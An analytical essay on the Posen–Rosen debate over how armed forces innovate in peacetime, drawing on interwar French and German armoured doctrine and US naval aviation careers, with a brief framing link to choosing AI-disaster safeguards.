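# Can militaries innovate without a war? The Posen–Rosen debate and what it implies for AI risk

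## Why it is hard for an armed force to learn in peacetime

The Posen–Rosen debate in political science is about how armed forces change their way of fighting between wars. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that they do so mainly when a foreign threat and their own civilian leaders press them to. Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that senior officers had made such changes from within, by giving officers who practised a new way of war a route to high command. Both rely on historical evidence, most of it from the first half of the twentieth century. The question also matters for AI because companies and governments preparing for an AI disaster have to choose their safeguards before any such disaster has shown which ones work.

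A military service (an army, navy, air force or marine corps, each with its own budget, career system and traditions) may go decades without a reliable test of its weapons, organisation or plans. A firm usually learns from its sales figures that a product is bad. But a service with a bad plan for the next war can train a generation of recruits in it and buy equipment to suit it before discovering the mistake in the first weeks of fighting. People then die because of the mistake, and sometimes the country is conquered. In 1940, for example, the German army defeated the French army in about six weeks.

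In peacetime, a service lacks feedback, meaning evidence from outcomes that shows whether a method works. Peacetime here means any period in which a service gets no results from major combat of its own, even if other countries are fighting.

### From uncertainty to caution

Posen worked through the consequences in lecture notes from about 2000, available on MIT OpenCourseWare as *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. The notes illustrate his argument with historical examples but don't test it against a set of cases, and he offers parts of it as hypotheses.

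The difficulty begins with the nature of combat, in which armed forces try to destroy one another directly. Posen can think of no other organisations with that explicit purpose, except perhaps rival criminal ones. Large businesses take many years to ruin each other and government departments seldom close, but a military force can be destroyed in a day. Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in one day in 1967, and Japan lost four aircraft carriers in one day at Midway in 1942. Posen recalls a remark, probably Churchill's, that Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded Britain's main battle fleet in the First World War, was the only man who could lose the war in an afternoon.

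Combat is also very hard to predict. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote of friction, the difficulty of making anything happen on a battlefield, and later observers have written of fog, the difficulty of finding out what is happening there. Both trouble a commander even when the enemy is not fighting very hard. In modern forces, fuel, repair, radio and reconnaissance must also work together, and a measure that protects one may cripple another. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraqi forces used their radios very sparingly to avoid American eavesdropping, which gave rise to the term "EMCON suicide", after the military abbreviation for emission control.

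Commanders know that a great deal can go wrong in war, but in peacetime they have few ways of finding out which things will. Armies almost never move a full corps of two or three divisions just to see what friction does to it, because doing so is too expensive and disruptive. Truly realistic training kills people, and a volunteer force that competes with private employers for recruits can accept only so many training deaths. Posen grants that war games and manoeuvres have become much better. But no exercise includes an enemy who is really trying to kill the participants, and people can interpret the results in more than one way.

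Suzanne Nielsen, a US Army officer and political scientist, argues in the Strategic Studies Institute's *An Army Transformed* (2010) that until a service faces an operational test, its leaders have trouble judging the methods they already use, let alone the alternatives. Neither side can prove its case, but reformers are at a disadvantage because the existing method has worked at least once, and whoever replaces it will answer for the deaths if the replacement fails. Nielsen's example is a tank commander who was protected by the armour of an M1 Abrams in the Gulf War and is understandably reluctant to accept lighter vehicles that rely on less proven technology.

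In peacetime, the lessons of the last war go out of date as civilian industry produces new technologies, governments acquire new enemies in new climates and terrain, and the public changes its mind about how many casualties it will accept. Posen concludes that the better a service is at deterring war, the less it knows about its ability to fight one.

The transition to conflict is Posen's term for the moment when untested troops meet a real enemy. He lists some that went badly for the US Army: Kasserine Pass in Tunisia, the inexperienced 106th Division in the Battle of the Bulge, and Task Force Smith, the first American ground unit to fight in Korea. Troops are more likely to hold together through such a shock if they have all learned the same way of fighting and know what the units beside them will do. A shared doctrine is therefore useful even if it is not the right one. "An agreed poor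 doctrine may be preferable to none at all," Posen writes of a force about to go to war, and he doubts that its commanders would switch even if someone could show them at the last minute that the doctrine was not quite right.

This argument is strongest for an army that will fight next month, because an army with ten years of peace ahead has time to agree on something better. But nobody can predict when the next war will start, so an officer who wants to put off a disruptive change can make the same argument every year.

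Loyalty limits dissent further. Orders may not get through in battle, and commanders have to trust subordinates to try to carry out their wishes anyway, so armies value and reward loyalty. Officers also have unusually strong personal reasons to be loyal. A doctor or lawyer can refuse clients, move to another practice and in some cases change countries, but an infantry officer has one possible employer, and the thought of leaving is frightening. Armies also tend to settle problems in private, which shuts outsiders out. As a result, a major who believes the service is preparing for the wrong war has few places to say so. Posen warns that loyalty "can easily drift into Conformity".

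Emotional attachments also make it harder for an armed force to learn in peacetime. War is far off and pay is modest, so people in the service get much of their satisfaction from belonging to a group. These groups form around the weapons of the service's last period of glory, such as the horse, the tank or the piloted fighter aircraft.

Secrecy also shields military plans from criticism. Officers have good reasons to hide their plans from an enemy, but the same rules keep civilians at home from examining them. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, went to great lengths to keep the details of the nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. Whatever the motive, this meant fewer people could notice a mistake.

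Posen therefore expects changes in doctrine and tactics to be very hard to achieve in peacetime, and harder the more of the organisation they touch. Changes that cross the boundary between two services should be the hardest. When General William DePuy was rewriting the US Army's doctrine in the 1970s, he decided that changing the army was hard enough without trying to change the air force too, and more or less ceded to the air force everything beyond an agreed line on the battlefield. Posen also expects new weapons to meet less resistance than the changes in tactics and organisation they require, a point he takes, with some reservations, from the strategist Bernard Brodie.

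This account explains military caution well, but it may overstate the case. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, objects that research on businesses and public agencies also often finds resistance to change, so the special nature of combat may explain less than students of the military suppose. Griffin also notes that many case studies show armed forces with a real appetite for change. Loyalty also doesn't always silence people. Nielsen cites the historian Williamson Murray on the German army between the world wars, where trust between ranks made it easier for officers to admit failures in exercises and learn from them. This evidence suggests that loyalty does harm mainly where commanders punish bad news.

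Missing feedback can also mislead a service that is willing to change. In *The Innovation Gamble*, a doctoral dissertation of June 2026, Magula examines why services sometimes make major, expensive changes in peacetime, then decide that the changes did not solve the problem and pay again to undo them. Across eight cases, services that tested a concept rigorously beforehand and controlled tactics, equipment and organisation together tended to keep their innovations, while those that skipped the tests or split the authority tended to reverse them. This is some evidence that peacetime testing is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about war, because Magula explains whether services kept their changes, and a service that nobody attacks can keep a bad idea for a long time.

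### Innovation, reform and doctrine

Writers on the subject use three words that ordinary speech runs together.

Military innovation is a major change in how a fighting branch operates, or the creation of a new one. This definition is close to Rosen's, which covers only a service's primary combat arms, such as infantry or armour. For example, between 1918 and 1943 the US Navy built up carrier aviation, a new combat arm that fought with aircraft launched from ships rather than guns, as battleships did.

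Reform means getting better at tasks that a service already accepts as its own. Nielsen studies one such reform, the US Army's overhaul of its training, personnel policy, organisation, doctrine and equipment between the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. The Army became far better, but its leaders thought throughout that its main task was large-scale conventional war, and they created no new combat branch. Reform can matter as much as innovation and take as long.

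Doctrine is a service's agreed account of how it will fight. The US Department of Defense describes it as authoritative but requiring judgement to apply. Examples include Active Defense, which DePuy drew up for stopping a Soviet armoured attack in Europe, and AirLand Battle, which replaced it in the early 1980s. A service can rewrite its doctrine while changing little else, or reform a great deal without rewriting it.

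The boundary between innovation and reform is not firm. Magula counts Active Defense and AirLand Battle among the eight innovations, while the Strategic Studies Institute study classifies the same army in the same years as a case of reform. The distinction matters because Rosen's theory is about innovation, and its hardest step is persuading officers to accept a new idea of what winning requires. A service that improves at a task it already values can skip that step, so a successful reform is weak evidence for or against his theory.

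### What the two authors dispute

Griffin notes that scholars often cite Posen as the father of military innovation studies, a field that began with his 1984 book on British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed the field and sorted it into four schools by what each saw as the main source of change. The first, whose leading figure is Posen, emphasizes relations between civilian leaders and the military. The second emphasizes rivalry between services, as in Andrew Bacevich's work on the US Army of the 1950s. The third, which scholars associate mainly with Rosen, emphasizes rivalry between branches of a single service. The fourth, which Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff did much to establish, emphasizes culture. Grissom observed that all four mostly studied change from the top down. Research on change from below has grown quickly since then, but most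 of it concerns Iraq and Afghanistan, and Griffin still found few good studies of superiors learning from junior ranks in peacetime.

Posen and Rosen both accept that armed forces can change in important ways between wars. Rosen's American peacetime cases include carrier aviation, amphibious landings (1905–40) and helicopter mobility (1944–65), and each took decades. But Posen thinks the decisive push comes from outside the service, while Rosen thinks it comes from senior officers inside it.

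If Posen is right, a government that leaves its armed services alone in peacetime should expect them to stagnate, so its ministers ought to intervene. Rosen's account implies that intervention may achieve little, and that anyone who wants to know whether a service is preparing for a new kind of war should look at which officers it promotes.

Posen and Rosen also seem to disagree about peacetime. In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Posen expects doctrine to change with great difficulty in peace, because so little can be proved. A review on the publisher's page for Rosen's book draws nearly the opposite lesson from it, that innovation seems easier in peace because the fog of war obscures everything. Both claims can be true. War produces evidence that peace does not, but in confused reports that reach people who are busy fighting. A peacetime staff has only thin evidence but years to think about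 it.

It is hard to tell whether civilians or officers drive military innovation, because in most real cases both were involved. Ministers controlled the money and approved the senior appointments, while officers wrote the manuals and trained the crews. A historian therefore has to judge whether the change would have happened without one of the two groups. The useful cases for this are those in which the groups wanted different things, or in which one acted well before the other.

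## Posen's account: threat and civilian intervention

Posen combines two theories with opposite implications. Organisation theory, the study of how large organisations behave, explains why an armed service will keep fighting the way it already knows. Balance-of-power theory, which attributes states' actions to the threats they face from one another, explains why political leaders will sometimes force a service to change. Posen tests both theories on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and finds balance-of-power theory more useful.

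For each country, Posen asks whether doctrine was offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well it fitted the government's political aims, and how innovative it was. His dispute with Rosen is mainly about innovation, but the other questions matter too, because a minister who discovers that the army's plans do not fit the country's foreign policy has a reason to interfere.

### Services left to themselves

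The leaders of a large organisation usually want more people, more money, more freedom from interference and fewer surprises. A new way of fighting threatens all of these. It makes senior officers' skills less valuable and may move money to another branch or service. It also replaces familiar procedures with untried ones, and outsiders will ask why the old way is no longer good enough. Officers may resist for these reasons without being selfish, because they may sincerely believe that a large, rich and independent army is good for the country.

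Posen thinks these motives are especially strong in officers, who have only one possible employer. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, a RAND study for the US Army, describe a more mundane obstacle. Staffs rely on standard procedures, and daily business crowds out long-term planning. People look for new solutions only when an immediate problem forces them to, and few peacetime problems are as immediate as a lost battle.

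The same motives should make a service prefer to attack. An attacker can carry out its own plan and disrupt the enemy's, which reduces uncertainty, and a plan to invade usually justifies a bigger army than a plan to defend a frontier. So Posen expects unsupervised services to drift towards doctrines that are offensive, out of date and poorly matched to what their governments want.

Posen allows for exceptions. A service may innovate after a serious failure, which discredits the officers who defended the old method. It may also innovate under outside pressure, or when it sees a chance to expand, because a new task that brings new money and posts need not take anything from the existing branches. The RAND list also includes "slack", meaning spare resources. As Isaacson and colleagues point out, successful organisations have slack, so it is odd to list it alongside failure. If both failure and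 success can lead to innovation, knowing that a service has failed or succeeded doesn't help much in predicting what it will do next. Outside pressure is the most clearly defined part of the theory, and the part Posen relies on most.

### How danger brings politicians in

No authority stands above states to protect them, so a state in danger must either find allies or strengthen its own forces. In quiet years political leaders have little reason to study military doctrine, because the work is slow and technical and leads to quarrels with generals whom the public respects. When a threat grows and leaders think they may soon have to fight, they want to know whether their forces can do what foreign policy requires. If the forces can't, leaders can use their control over budgets and senior appointments to reform them.

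Posen expects this pressure to be strongest in states that want to change the map by force, because they need an army that is ready to attack, and in states without allies, because they have only their own forces to rely on. Isaacson and colleagues adopt his reasoning. Germany in the mid-1930s fitted both descriptions.

Even a determined minister finds it difficult to intervene, because a military service has ways to resist. According to Posen's MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a service in a country that faces any plausible threat has a large budget, public prestige and a reputation for technical expertise, which give it considerable influence over the tasks politicians set it. It can also withhold information from them. Posen asks whether Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, understood that the army's war plan required a surprise attack in Belgium before Germany had finished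 mobilising. If he didn't, he had less time for diplomacy than he thought.

Posen's account relies on mavericks, officers with unorthodox ideas who are willing to work with civilians against their service's own leadership. As Small Wars Journal summarises the argument, politicians lack the knowledge to develop new doctrine themselves, so they need mavericks. A minister can reject a general's plan but needs a maverick to draft a better one, and the maverick needs the minister's power to impose it. However, a minister who can't write doctrine will also have trouble telling a good maverick from a bad one.

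Politicians usually intervene because they expect a war, and much less often because one has already begun. The German army formed its first armoured divisions in 1935, four years before Germany invaded Poland, and Britain built its air defences, Posen's third case, before it was bombed on a large scale in the Second World War. His theory is therefore about peacetime, when fear of a particular enemy substitutes for feedback from combat. Fear is an imperfect substitute because it can convince a government that its army needs to change without showing it how.

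The threat also has to prompt politicians to intervene. Posen writes in his notes that a service whose country is more exposed will probably behave more competitively in peacetime, but that this "does not necessarily cause innovation". Officers who feel threatened may just train harder in the methods they already have.

Posen uses the level of threat to determine which of his two opposed theories should apply. When danger is low, organisation theory predicts that the service's own preferences will win. When danger is high, balance-of-power theory predicts that politicians will step in and that the important changes in doctrine will follow. Without this rule, he could explain any outcome by citing organisation theory when an army stagnates and balance-of-power theory when it innovates. France and Germany are both difficult cases for these predictions. France was in great danger after 1933,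 but its army's doctrine hardly changed. Germany's doctrine did change, but much of the change may have come too early to fit Posen's prediction.

### France and the methodical battle

Between the wars the French army planned to fight what it called the methodical battle. Commanders would prepare an attack as a series of short advances under massed artillery fire, halting after each one so that the guns could move forward. Senior headquarters made the decisions, and junior officers kept to the timetable. Most tanks moved with the infantry at its pace. The army set out this doctrine in its instructions of 1921 and kept the essentials when it revised them in 1936. This doctrine suited a slow war of attrition and an army that expected to be attacked and to stop the attack.

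The French army adapted quickly during the First World War and made heavy use of machines. According to *A Clash of Military Cultures*, a comparison of French and German attitudes to technology, the French had 100,000 motor vehicles on the Western Front in 1918, not counting tanks, while the German army had never had more than 40,000 in use. British squadrons were flying French aircraft because British industry couldn't build enough good ones. In Posen's account, the French army later became rigid because it had won, had no failure to make up for, and no longer faced the pressure of war.

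Posen explains French politicians' failure to restore that pressure once Hitler was in power by pointing out that a threatened state can also look for allies. French leaders wanted Britain to share the burden of a war with Germany, and a defensive doctrine was a reasonable way to get that, since it promised to hold the Germans until British help arrived. Organisation theory alone doesn't explain this doctrine, because it predicts that an army following its own interests will prefer to attack. Posen's explanation also fits his note that General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief of staff for much of the 1930s, seems to have spent too much time on diplomacy and alliances at the expense of his duties as a soldier.

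But this answer makes the theory harder to prove wrong, because it now claims that danger makes politicians intervene or look for allies, rather than simply intervene. Posen can partly justify the change by pointing out that France had a plausible ally and Germany, which was threatening most of its neighbours, didn't. Still, someone applying the theory in 1934 could not have predicted with much confidence what French ministers would do.

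France even had a maverick in Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, who in 1934 proposed a professional armoured corps of about 100,000 men. The politician Paul Reynaud took up the idea in parliament the following year, but military and political leaders rejected it. In Posen's terms, France had the officer and a sympathetic civilian, but Reynaud wasn't running the war ministry. However, many politicians, especially on the left, opposed the idea because they feared that a professional army might turn against the Republic, a fear that had little to do with Germany.

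Kier's *Imagining War* builds a rival explanation on this kind of fear. French politicians' arguments over conscription were largely about who would control force at home. The left wanted a citizen army of men who served briefly and went back to their families, and in 1928 parliament cut the term of service to one year. French officers believed that men with a year's training could not attack or improvise and could be trusted only in a tightly controlled defence, and they based their doctrine on that belief.

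Kier's argument depends on the fact that the law fixed how long men served but not how they should fight. Officers with a different view of what soldiers could do might have responded to the same restriction with a different doctrine. Kier calls such shared views organisational culture, and argues that neither the army's institutional interests nor the international balance of power can explain the French officers' choice. She also rejects the familiar story that the French had simply learned the lessons of the First World War too well.

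If Kier is right, Posen is wrong to say that civilians left the army alone, because the army was reacting to a condition that civilians had set. But part of his claim still holds, since no minister compared the army's manual with the German threat and demanded changes. The politicians shaped doctrine without meaning to and, as far as anyone can tell, without much interest in the result. This complicates the case for more civilian intervention, because French politicians did use their power over the army, for domestic reasons, and probably made it less able to adapt.

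It is less clear how much of the explanation depends on culture. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives a more practical account, in which one-year service and heavy reliance on reservists made large manoeuvres difficult and disruptive, so the French trained whole divisions less often than the Germans did. On this view, any army with so little practice might have stuck to a simple, centralised method. France returned to two years' service in 1935 but kept the methodical battle in its 1936 instructions, which suggests that habits of mind mattered as well as the conscription law. This evidence is weak, because the longer service was mainly meant to make up for the low birth rate of the war years, and because a year is not long for rewriting a doctrine. The army was also not completely static, since its cavalry set up a light mechanised division in the mid-1930s.

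Isaacson and colleagues leave culture out of their study because, they argue, cultural explanations have predicted poorly. That is sensible for a study meant to give intelligence analysts a list of warning signs. But it doesn't show that Kier misread the French army, since an explanation can be right about one case and still be of little use for forecasting the next.

Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, a review of Kier's book, objects to calling the French doctrine bad because France lost in 1940. He blames the defeat on how badly France and Britain carried out their doctrines, not on the doctrines themselves. Posen and Kier can both accept much of this, because both mainly try to explain where the doctrine came from. But his argument weakens the use of France as a warning. A government can't assume from the defeat alone that a minister who had forced the army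 to adopt armoured warfare in 1935 would have saved the country.

### Germany and the panzer division

In October 1935 the German army formally established three panzer divisions. Each had nearly 12,000 men and combined a tank brigade with motorised infantry and artillery, and with smaller reconnaissance, engineering and anti-tank units. According to Pöhlmann's *Hitler's Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, tanks in 1916–18 had cleared a way through trenches for the infantry. The new divisions were meant to break through the enemy's front by themselves, disrupt his command and attack his rear, with the main forces following. Most modern armies had experience only of armoured brigades, and had considered and rejected divisions.

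Posen credits a good part of this to Hitler, who intended to fight, was surrounded by states that might combine against him, and backed officers who offered a quick way to win. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* gives a similar account, in which Hitler enthusiastically supported Heinz Guderian and his ideas, and the army had ten panzer divisions when it attacked France. Guderian seems to fit the role of the maverick. His memoirs portray him as a lone visionary who fights a conservative general staff until Hitler recognizes the value of tanks.

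Much of this story comes from Guderian himself, and Pöhlmann finds little support for the lonely struggle. Guderian never experienced a tank attack in the First World War, though his memoirs hint that he did. From 1931 he was chief of staff to General Oswald Lutz, the inspector of motor troops, who protected and promoted the work. Guderian also had a team of able subordinates. His supposed enemy was Ludwig Beck, the chief of the general staff. Pöhlmann thinks Beck was mostly doing his job of balancing the demands of every branch of a rapidly growing army, and gives him part of the credit for the panzer force. According to HistoryNet's *Guderian*, a review of Russell Hart's biography, Hart presents Guderian as one of many German tank experts before the war. Lutz and Ernst Volckheim, who had commanded tanks in the First World War, were just as important. The review adds that prominent historians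 such as Basil Liddell Hart and Kenneth Macksey had trusted Guderian's version too readily. That version was still the standard one when Posen published in 1984.

In Posen's theory, a maverick needs a politician to get past his superiors, but Lutz was one of those superiors. The army had appointed him, and he used his post in the ordinary way.

The dates are a second difficulty. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build, import or keep tanks, but the army began working around the ban long before Hitler took power. Its transport department studied tanks in secret from the mid-1920s. Soldiers used dummy tanks on manoeuvres, and German crews tested prototypes at a training area in the Soviet Union. Above all, officers read foreign writers, especially the British. Pöhlmann writes that by 1928 Guderian and others had learned enough to begin fitting what they had read into German doctrine.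 The debate that produced the panzer division ran from 1929 to 1934, so it was more than half over when Hitler became chancellor.

Other historians trace the reforms back further. *Unleashing the Blitzkrieg*, a thesis on the interwar army, describes how officers painstakingly reviewed the lessons of the First World War, developed them into theories of modern war, taught these throughout the army's schools and tested them in large field manoeuvres. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army in the early 1920s, was central to this work. Citino, drawing on archives and the army's autumn manoeuvres, credits Seeckt, Lutz and Wilhelm Groener with the reforms and argues that they laid the groundwork for Hitler's rearmament. Groener is hard to place on either side of the debate because he was a political leader, as defence minister from 1928 to 1932, but also a retired general who had been one of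 the most senior officers in the wartime army.

Posen can still plausibly explain German innovation in the 1920s. Organisation theory allows for innovation after failure, and the German army had suffered a severe defeat. Foreign governments had then cut it to 100,000 men and banned its best weapons. Pöhlmann observes that the German military had been rather reluctant about tanks during the war but became extraordinarily interested in them once they were forbidden. Such a small army could not win by mass, so it had good reason to think about movement. These pressures all came from outside the service, but they weren't the kind Posen emphasises, since no German politician looked at the army's doctrine and ordered something better.

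The contrast between a defeated Germany and a victorious France doesn't prove that failure was the cause either. Isaacson and colleagues note Rosen's argument that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for military innovation. The two armies also differed in other ways that mattered. The treaty required German soldiers to enlist for twelve years, while most French soldiers served for one. Long-service professionals can practise complicated manoeuvres that new conscripts can't, whether or not their army has recently lost a war.

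Hitler's contribution came later and was mainly one of scale. Mass production of tanks began only in the spring of 1934. Early models were poor because the government wanted numbers quickly, and the cost of armoured formations remained the most pressing problem. Pöhlmann lists the panzer force among Hitler's achievements as well as Beck's, since Hitler had an intuitive grasp of the weapons his war of conquest would need. Hitler also used his power over appointments. In early 1938, when the panzer divisions were already more than two years old, he removed much of the army's leadership, and Guderian took over Lutz's command.

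The closest match to Posen's theory comes from the war itself. In the winter of 1939–40, General Erich von Manstein proposed sending the main armoured force through the Ardennes to cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Franz Halder, who had succeeded Beck, opposed the plan at first. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, an essay on Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign, reports that Hitler's intervention ensured its adoption. A political leader sided with an unorthodox officer against the army's chiefs, and the decision had major consequences. But it concerned a single campaign plan, and Germany was already at war. The same essay calls it a myth that the army's leaders had planned the campaign as a Blitzkrieg. If so, many senior officers fully accepted armoured warfare only after it had worked in France, which makes the German case a weaker example of peacetime innovation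 for both Posen and his critics.

### How much of the theory survives

The German evidence suggests separating the invention of a new way of fighting from the decision to pay for it. German officers did most of the inventing in the 1920s and early 1930s, with very little money and no tanks. Expanding from a test division in the winter of 1934–35 to ten panzer divisions in 1940 required a government that expected war and was willing to spend. Posen's theory explains this expansion well. It is probably also right that officers alone would have moved more slowly, but nobody can say how much more slowly, because the army was already planning to rearm before Hitler came to power.

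Isaacson and colleagues reached a similarly split result by a different method. They tested hypotheses from several theories of innovation, including Posen's, against the Israeli armed forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932–35 between Bolivia and Paraguay. Their final list of signs that a military will innovate includes serious external threats and ambitions to change the status quo, as Posen would expect. It also includes Rosen's conditions, that senior officers champion a new approach and open careers for reformers. The list includes recent failure only as a possible sign and omits civilian intervention.

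This is modest evidence. All three cases were successes, so the study can't show how often the same conditions led to nothing, and it acknowledges the need for more cases. The forces it covers were also fighting, or had recently fought, for most of the period. Civilian intervention should matter most when a military has no combat to learn from, and the cases don't cover that situation.

The US Navy's record is a more direct challenge to Posen's theory. Sloan (1994), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation*, a thesis by a serving naval officer, sets the theory aside as a model because no major innovation in the US Navy has supported it. Sloan makes this strong claim in a footnote without arguing it case by case, and a naval officer may be inclined to think well of his own service. The navy spent the years between the wars preparing to fight Japan, so it certainly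 anticipated a threat. If Sloan is right, its officers responded to that threat without politicians forcing them to.

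## Rosen's account: senior officers and new careers

Rosen based his theory partly on the same navy's record. He introduced it in a 1988 article in the journal *International Security* and expanded it in his 1991 book, *Winning the Next War*. The book treats innovation in peace, innovation in war and the invention of new weapons as separate problems. Rosen based his explanation of peacetime innovation on American and British forces in the twentieth century, and he warns that it may not hold for armed forces with very different traditions, such as those of the Soviet Union or Japan.

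### How a new way of war reaches the top

The process begins with a lasting change in what Rosen calls the security environment, the economic, political and technological conditions that neither a country's own armed forces nor its enemies control. When the United States took the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898, for example, its navy acquired a long ocean route to defend, whatever Japan's intentions were at the time. While Posen's politicians react to a particular enemy, Rosen's officers react to a situation that may last for decades, and they can do so while knowing little about the enemy. American intelligence on the Japanese navy was weak between the wars. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997), which compares the British and American navies, reports that players in American war games usually gave the Japanese side aircraft with the same characteristics as the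 US Navy's own.

Some senior officers then develop a theory of victory, Rosen's term for an explanation of what the next war will be like and how officers must fight to win it. They turn the theory into daily tasks on which superiors judge their officers. For naval aviators in the 1920s, these tasks included scouting for the enemy fleet and spotting, which meant watching where a battleship's shells landed so that the gunners could correct their aim. The senior officers also create a promotion pathway to high command, and Rosen's theory depends on this pathway. After that, the service mostly has to wait for officers trained in the new methods to replace retiring officers trained in the old ones.

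Rosen puts so much weight on promotion because a navy can't hire its admirals from outside. Everyone who will command the fleet in twenty-five years is already a junior officer in it, and junior officers notice which specialities lead to command. Van Tol writes that most of those who wanted a naval career after the First World War made their choices with advancement in mind, and many tried to limit their professional risk. If flying usually ends a career at a middling rank, ambitious officers will avoid it, and the few enthusiasts who fly anyway won't rise high enough to sit on the boards that decide what the navy buys.

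A minister's order has much less effect. Orders to innovate are usually vague, and officers can comply on paper while carrying on as before. The officers also outlast the minister, who leaves after a few years. In Rosen's account, civilians can protect a change that officers have already begun, or speed it up with money, but they rarely create one that lasts. They may approve a new chief, but only from a small group of candidates whom the service has spent decades selecting.

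Rosen thinks mavericks fail for a related reason. They break the chain of command, so their colleagues stop trusting them and they lose their influence over other officers' careers. His example is Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the US Army's air service, who campaigned in public for an independent air force, accused the Navy of incompetence and was court-martialled in 1925. Rosen accepts that Mitchell publicised the issue, but argues that people like him tend to harden a service's resistance. Ivy (1997), in *The Paradoxical Paradigm*, goes further and blames Mitchell for preventing the separate air force he wanted.

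Mitchell did help the Navy, however. Naval officers wanted to keep their aircraft out of his proposed air force, and in van Tol's account his campaign forced them to demonstrate what those aircraft could do at sea. Rosen's claim is about mavericks' influence within their own services, so Mitchell's effect on the Navy doesn't refute it. But it suggests that Rosen may underrate mavericks by looking mainly at whether their superiors listened.

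### Naval aviation as a career system

Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until he died in an airship crash in 1933. His earlier career was conventional. He had graduated from the Naval Academy, won the Medal of Honor at Vera Cruz in 1914 and commanded the battleship *Mississippi*. According to Jelonek, who studied interwar naval aviation to advise the US Air Force on its space officers, the *Mississippi* used aircraft for spotting in the gunnery exercises of 1920 and scored nearly as high as all the other battleships combined.

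In 1921 Moffett wrote that he found no opposition to aviation in the Navy, only indifference and lack of knowledge. He tried to remedy this by putting aircraft on as many ships as possible and presenting them as a help to the battleship. He told a Navy board in 1924 that it was foolish to think aeroplanes would make battleships obsolete. This was tactful, and roughly true at the time, since naval aircraft of the 1920s could not carry a bomb capable of sinking a battleship.

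The history doesn't follow Rosen's sequence neatly. The full theory of victory, in which carriers strike independently at enemy fleets and bases, came late, and van Tol dates its achievement to 1944. The Navy began building careers for aviators in the 1920s, when nearly all its leaders still expected battleships to decide a war. The career path seems to have mattered partly because it kept good aviators in the Navy while they worked out what carriers were for.

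The Navy had already mishandled one new technology, the steam engine. In 1842 Congress created a separate corps of engineers, whose members lost the chance to command ships. Engineers and deck officers feuded until Congress merged them in 1899. Jelonek estimates that the quarrel delayed the full acceptance of steam engineering by at least forty years. With this in mind, the Navy kept its aviators in the line, the body of officers eligible to command ships. An academy graduate spent two years at sea, learned to fly at Pensacola in Florida, served as a pilot and then went back to sea. Many aviators disliked the sea duty, but without it they could not have commanded a carrier.

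Finding aviators senior enough to command was harder. The act that created the bureau required 30 percent of its officers of commander's rank and above to qualify as aviation observers within a year. Observers learned the fundamentals of flying but were not fully trained pilots. The Navy had too few senior officers with this training, so Moffett set up an observers' course for commanders and captains that ran at Pensacola from 1921 to 1931. Some senior officers trained as pilots instead, including Captain Ernest King in 1927 and Captain William Halsey in 1934. The career pilots suspected these men of opportunism and called them "Johnnie-come-latelies". Moffett reassured the pilots by appointing Theodore Ellyson, the Navy's first aviator, to head the bureau's plans division.

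Captain Joseph Reeves had run the tactics department at the Naval War College, where war games convinced him that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could keep in the air. In 1925 Moffett sent him to the experimental carrier *Langley* to test his ideas. Reeves found ways to launch and land more aircraft, and within about a year the Navy regarded the ship as operational. By the mid-1930s he commanded the whole US Fleet. Yet van Tol found no record from the 1930s of War College games that explored the use of many carriers together, and is puzzled that Reeves didn't ask for them, since he presumably could have. Putting an officer from the new branch at the top didn't guarantee that the Navy would develop the next idea.

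On 24 June 1926 Congress wrote the career route into law. According to HistoryCentral, the act reserved the command of air stations, flying schools and tactical flying units for naval aviators, and the command of aircraft carriers and seaplane tenders for naval aviators or observers. Because observers qualified, the Navy could immediately give carriers to captains who had taken Moffett's course. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* quotes a writer who says that any senior officer who wanted a carrier had to be a pilot, which slightly overstates the law but describes the incentive well. The rule survives in Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the military and now reserves carriers for naval aviators and naval flight officers, a category that replaced observers in 1970.

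### What Congress contributed

The 1926 act is awkward for Rosen's theory because civilians passed it. Congress was following the advice of the Morrow Board, which President Calvin Coolidge had appointed the year before to study military aviation. Congress had also created Moffett's bureau, and President Warren Harding had appointed Moffett to run it. Moffett kept the post for an unprecedented twelve years, helped by lobbying from businessmen he had befriended near Chicago, including William Wrigley. Van Tol judges that Congress could advance an idea even against substantial military opposition. Posen could therefore fairly say that civilians created part of the promotion pathway central to Rosen's theory.

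Rosen would probably reply that they were speeding up a change that officers had already begun. The observers' course was about five years old when the act passed. Moffett had told the Morrow Board that observers should command aviation units until the younger pilots had earned senior rank through the normal selection process. Commander John Towers, the Navy's third aviator, had also testified that aviation must remain part of the line. The act did not promote anybody, because boards of naval officers still chose the captains and admirals. Jelonek's study supports this reply, finding that Moffett's political connections and the bureau's legal status protected naval aviation from Mitchell and his allies but did little to win over the fleet.

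This explains well who had the idea, but it is weaker on who had the power. The Bureau of Navigation, not Moffett, controlled his aviators' assignments, and two of its chiefs in this period, Admirals William Shoemaker and Richard Leigh, refused to treat aviators as different from other officers. A later chief could have cancelled an internal rule about carrier commands, but only Congress could repeal the act. Here civilians exercised the control over careers that Rosen thinks they usually lack. But they were working with Moffett, so the episode is little evidence of whether they could have imposed a new career route on a navy whose admirals all opposed it.

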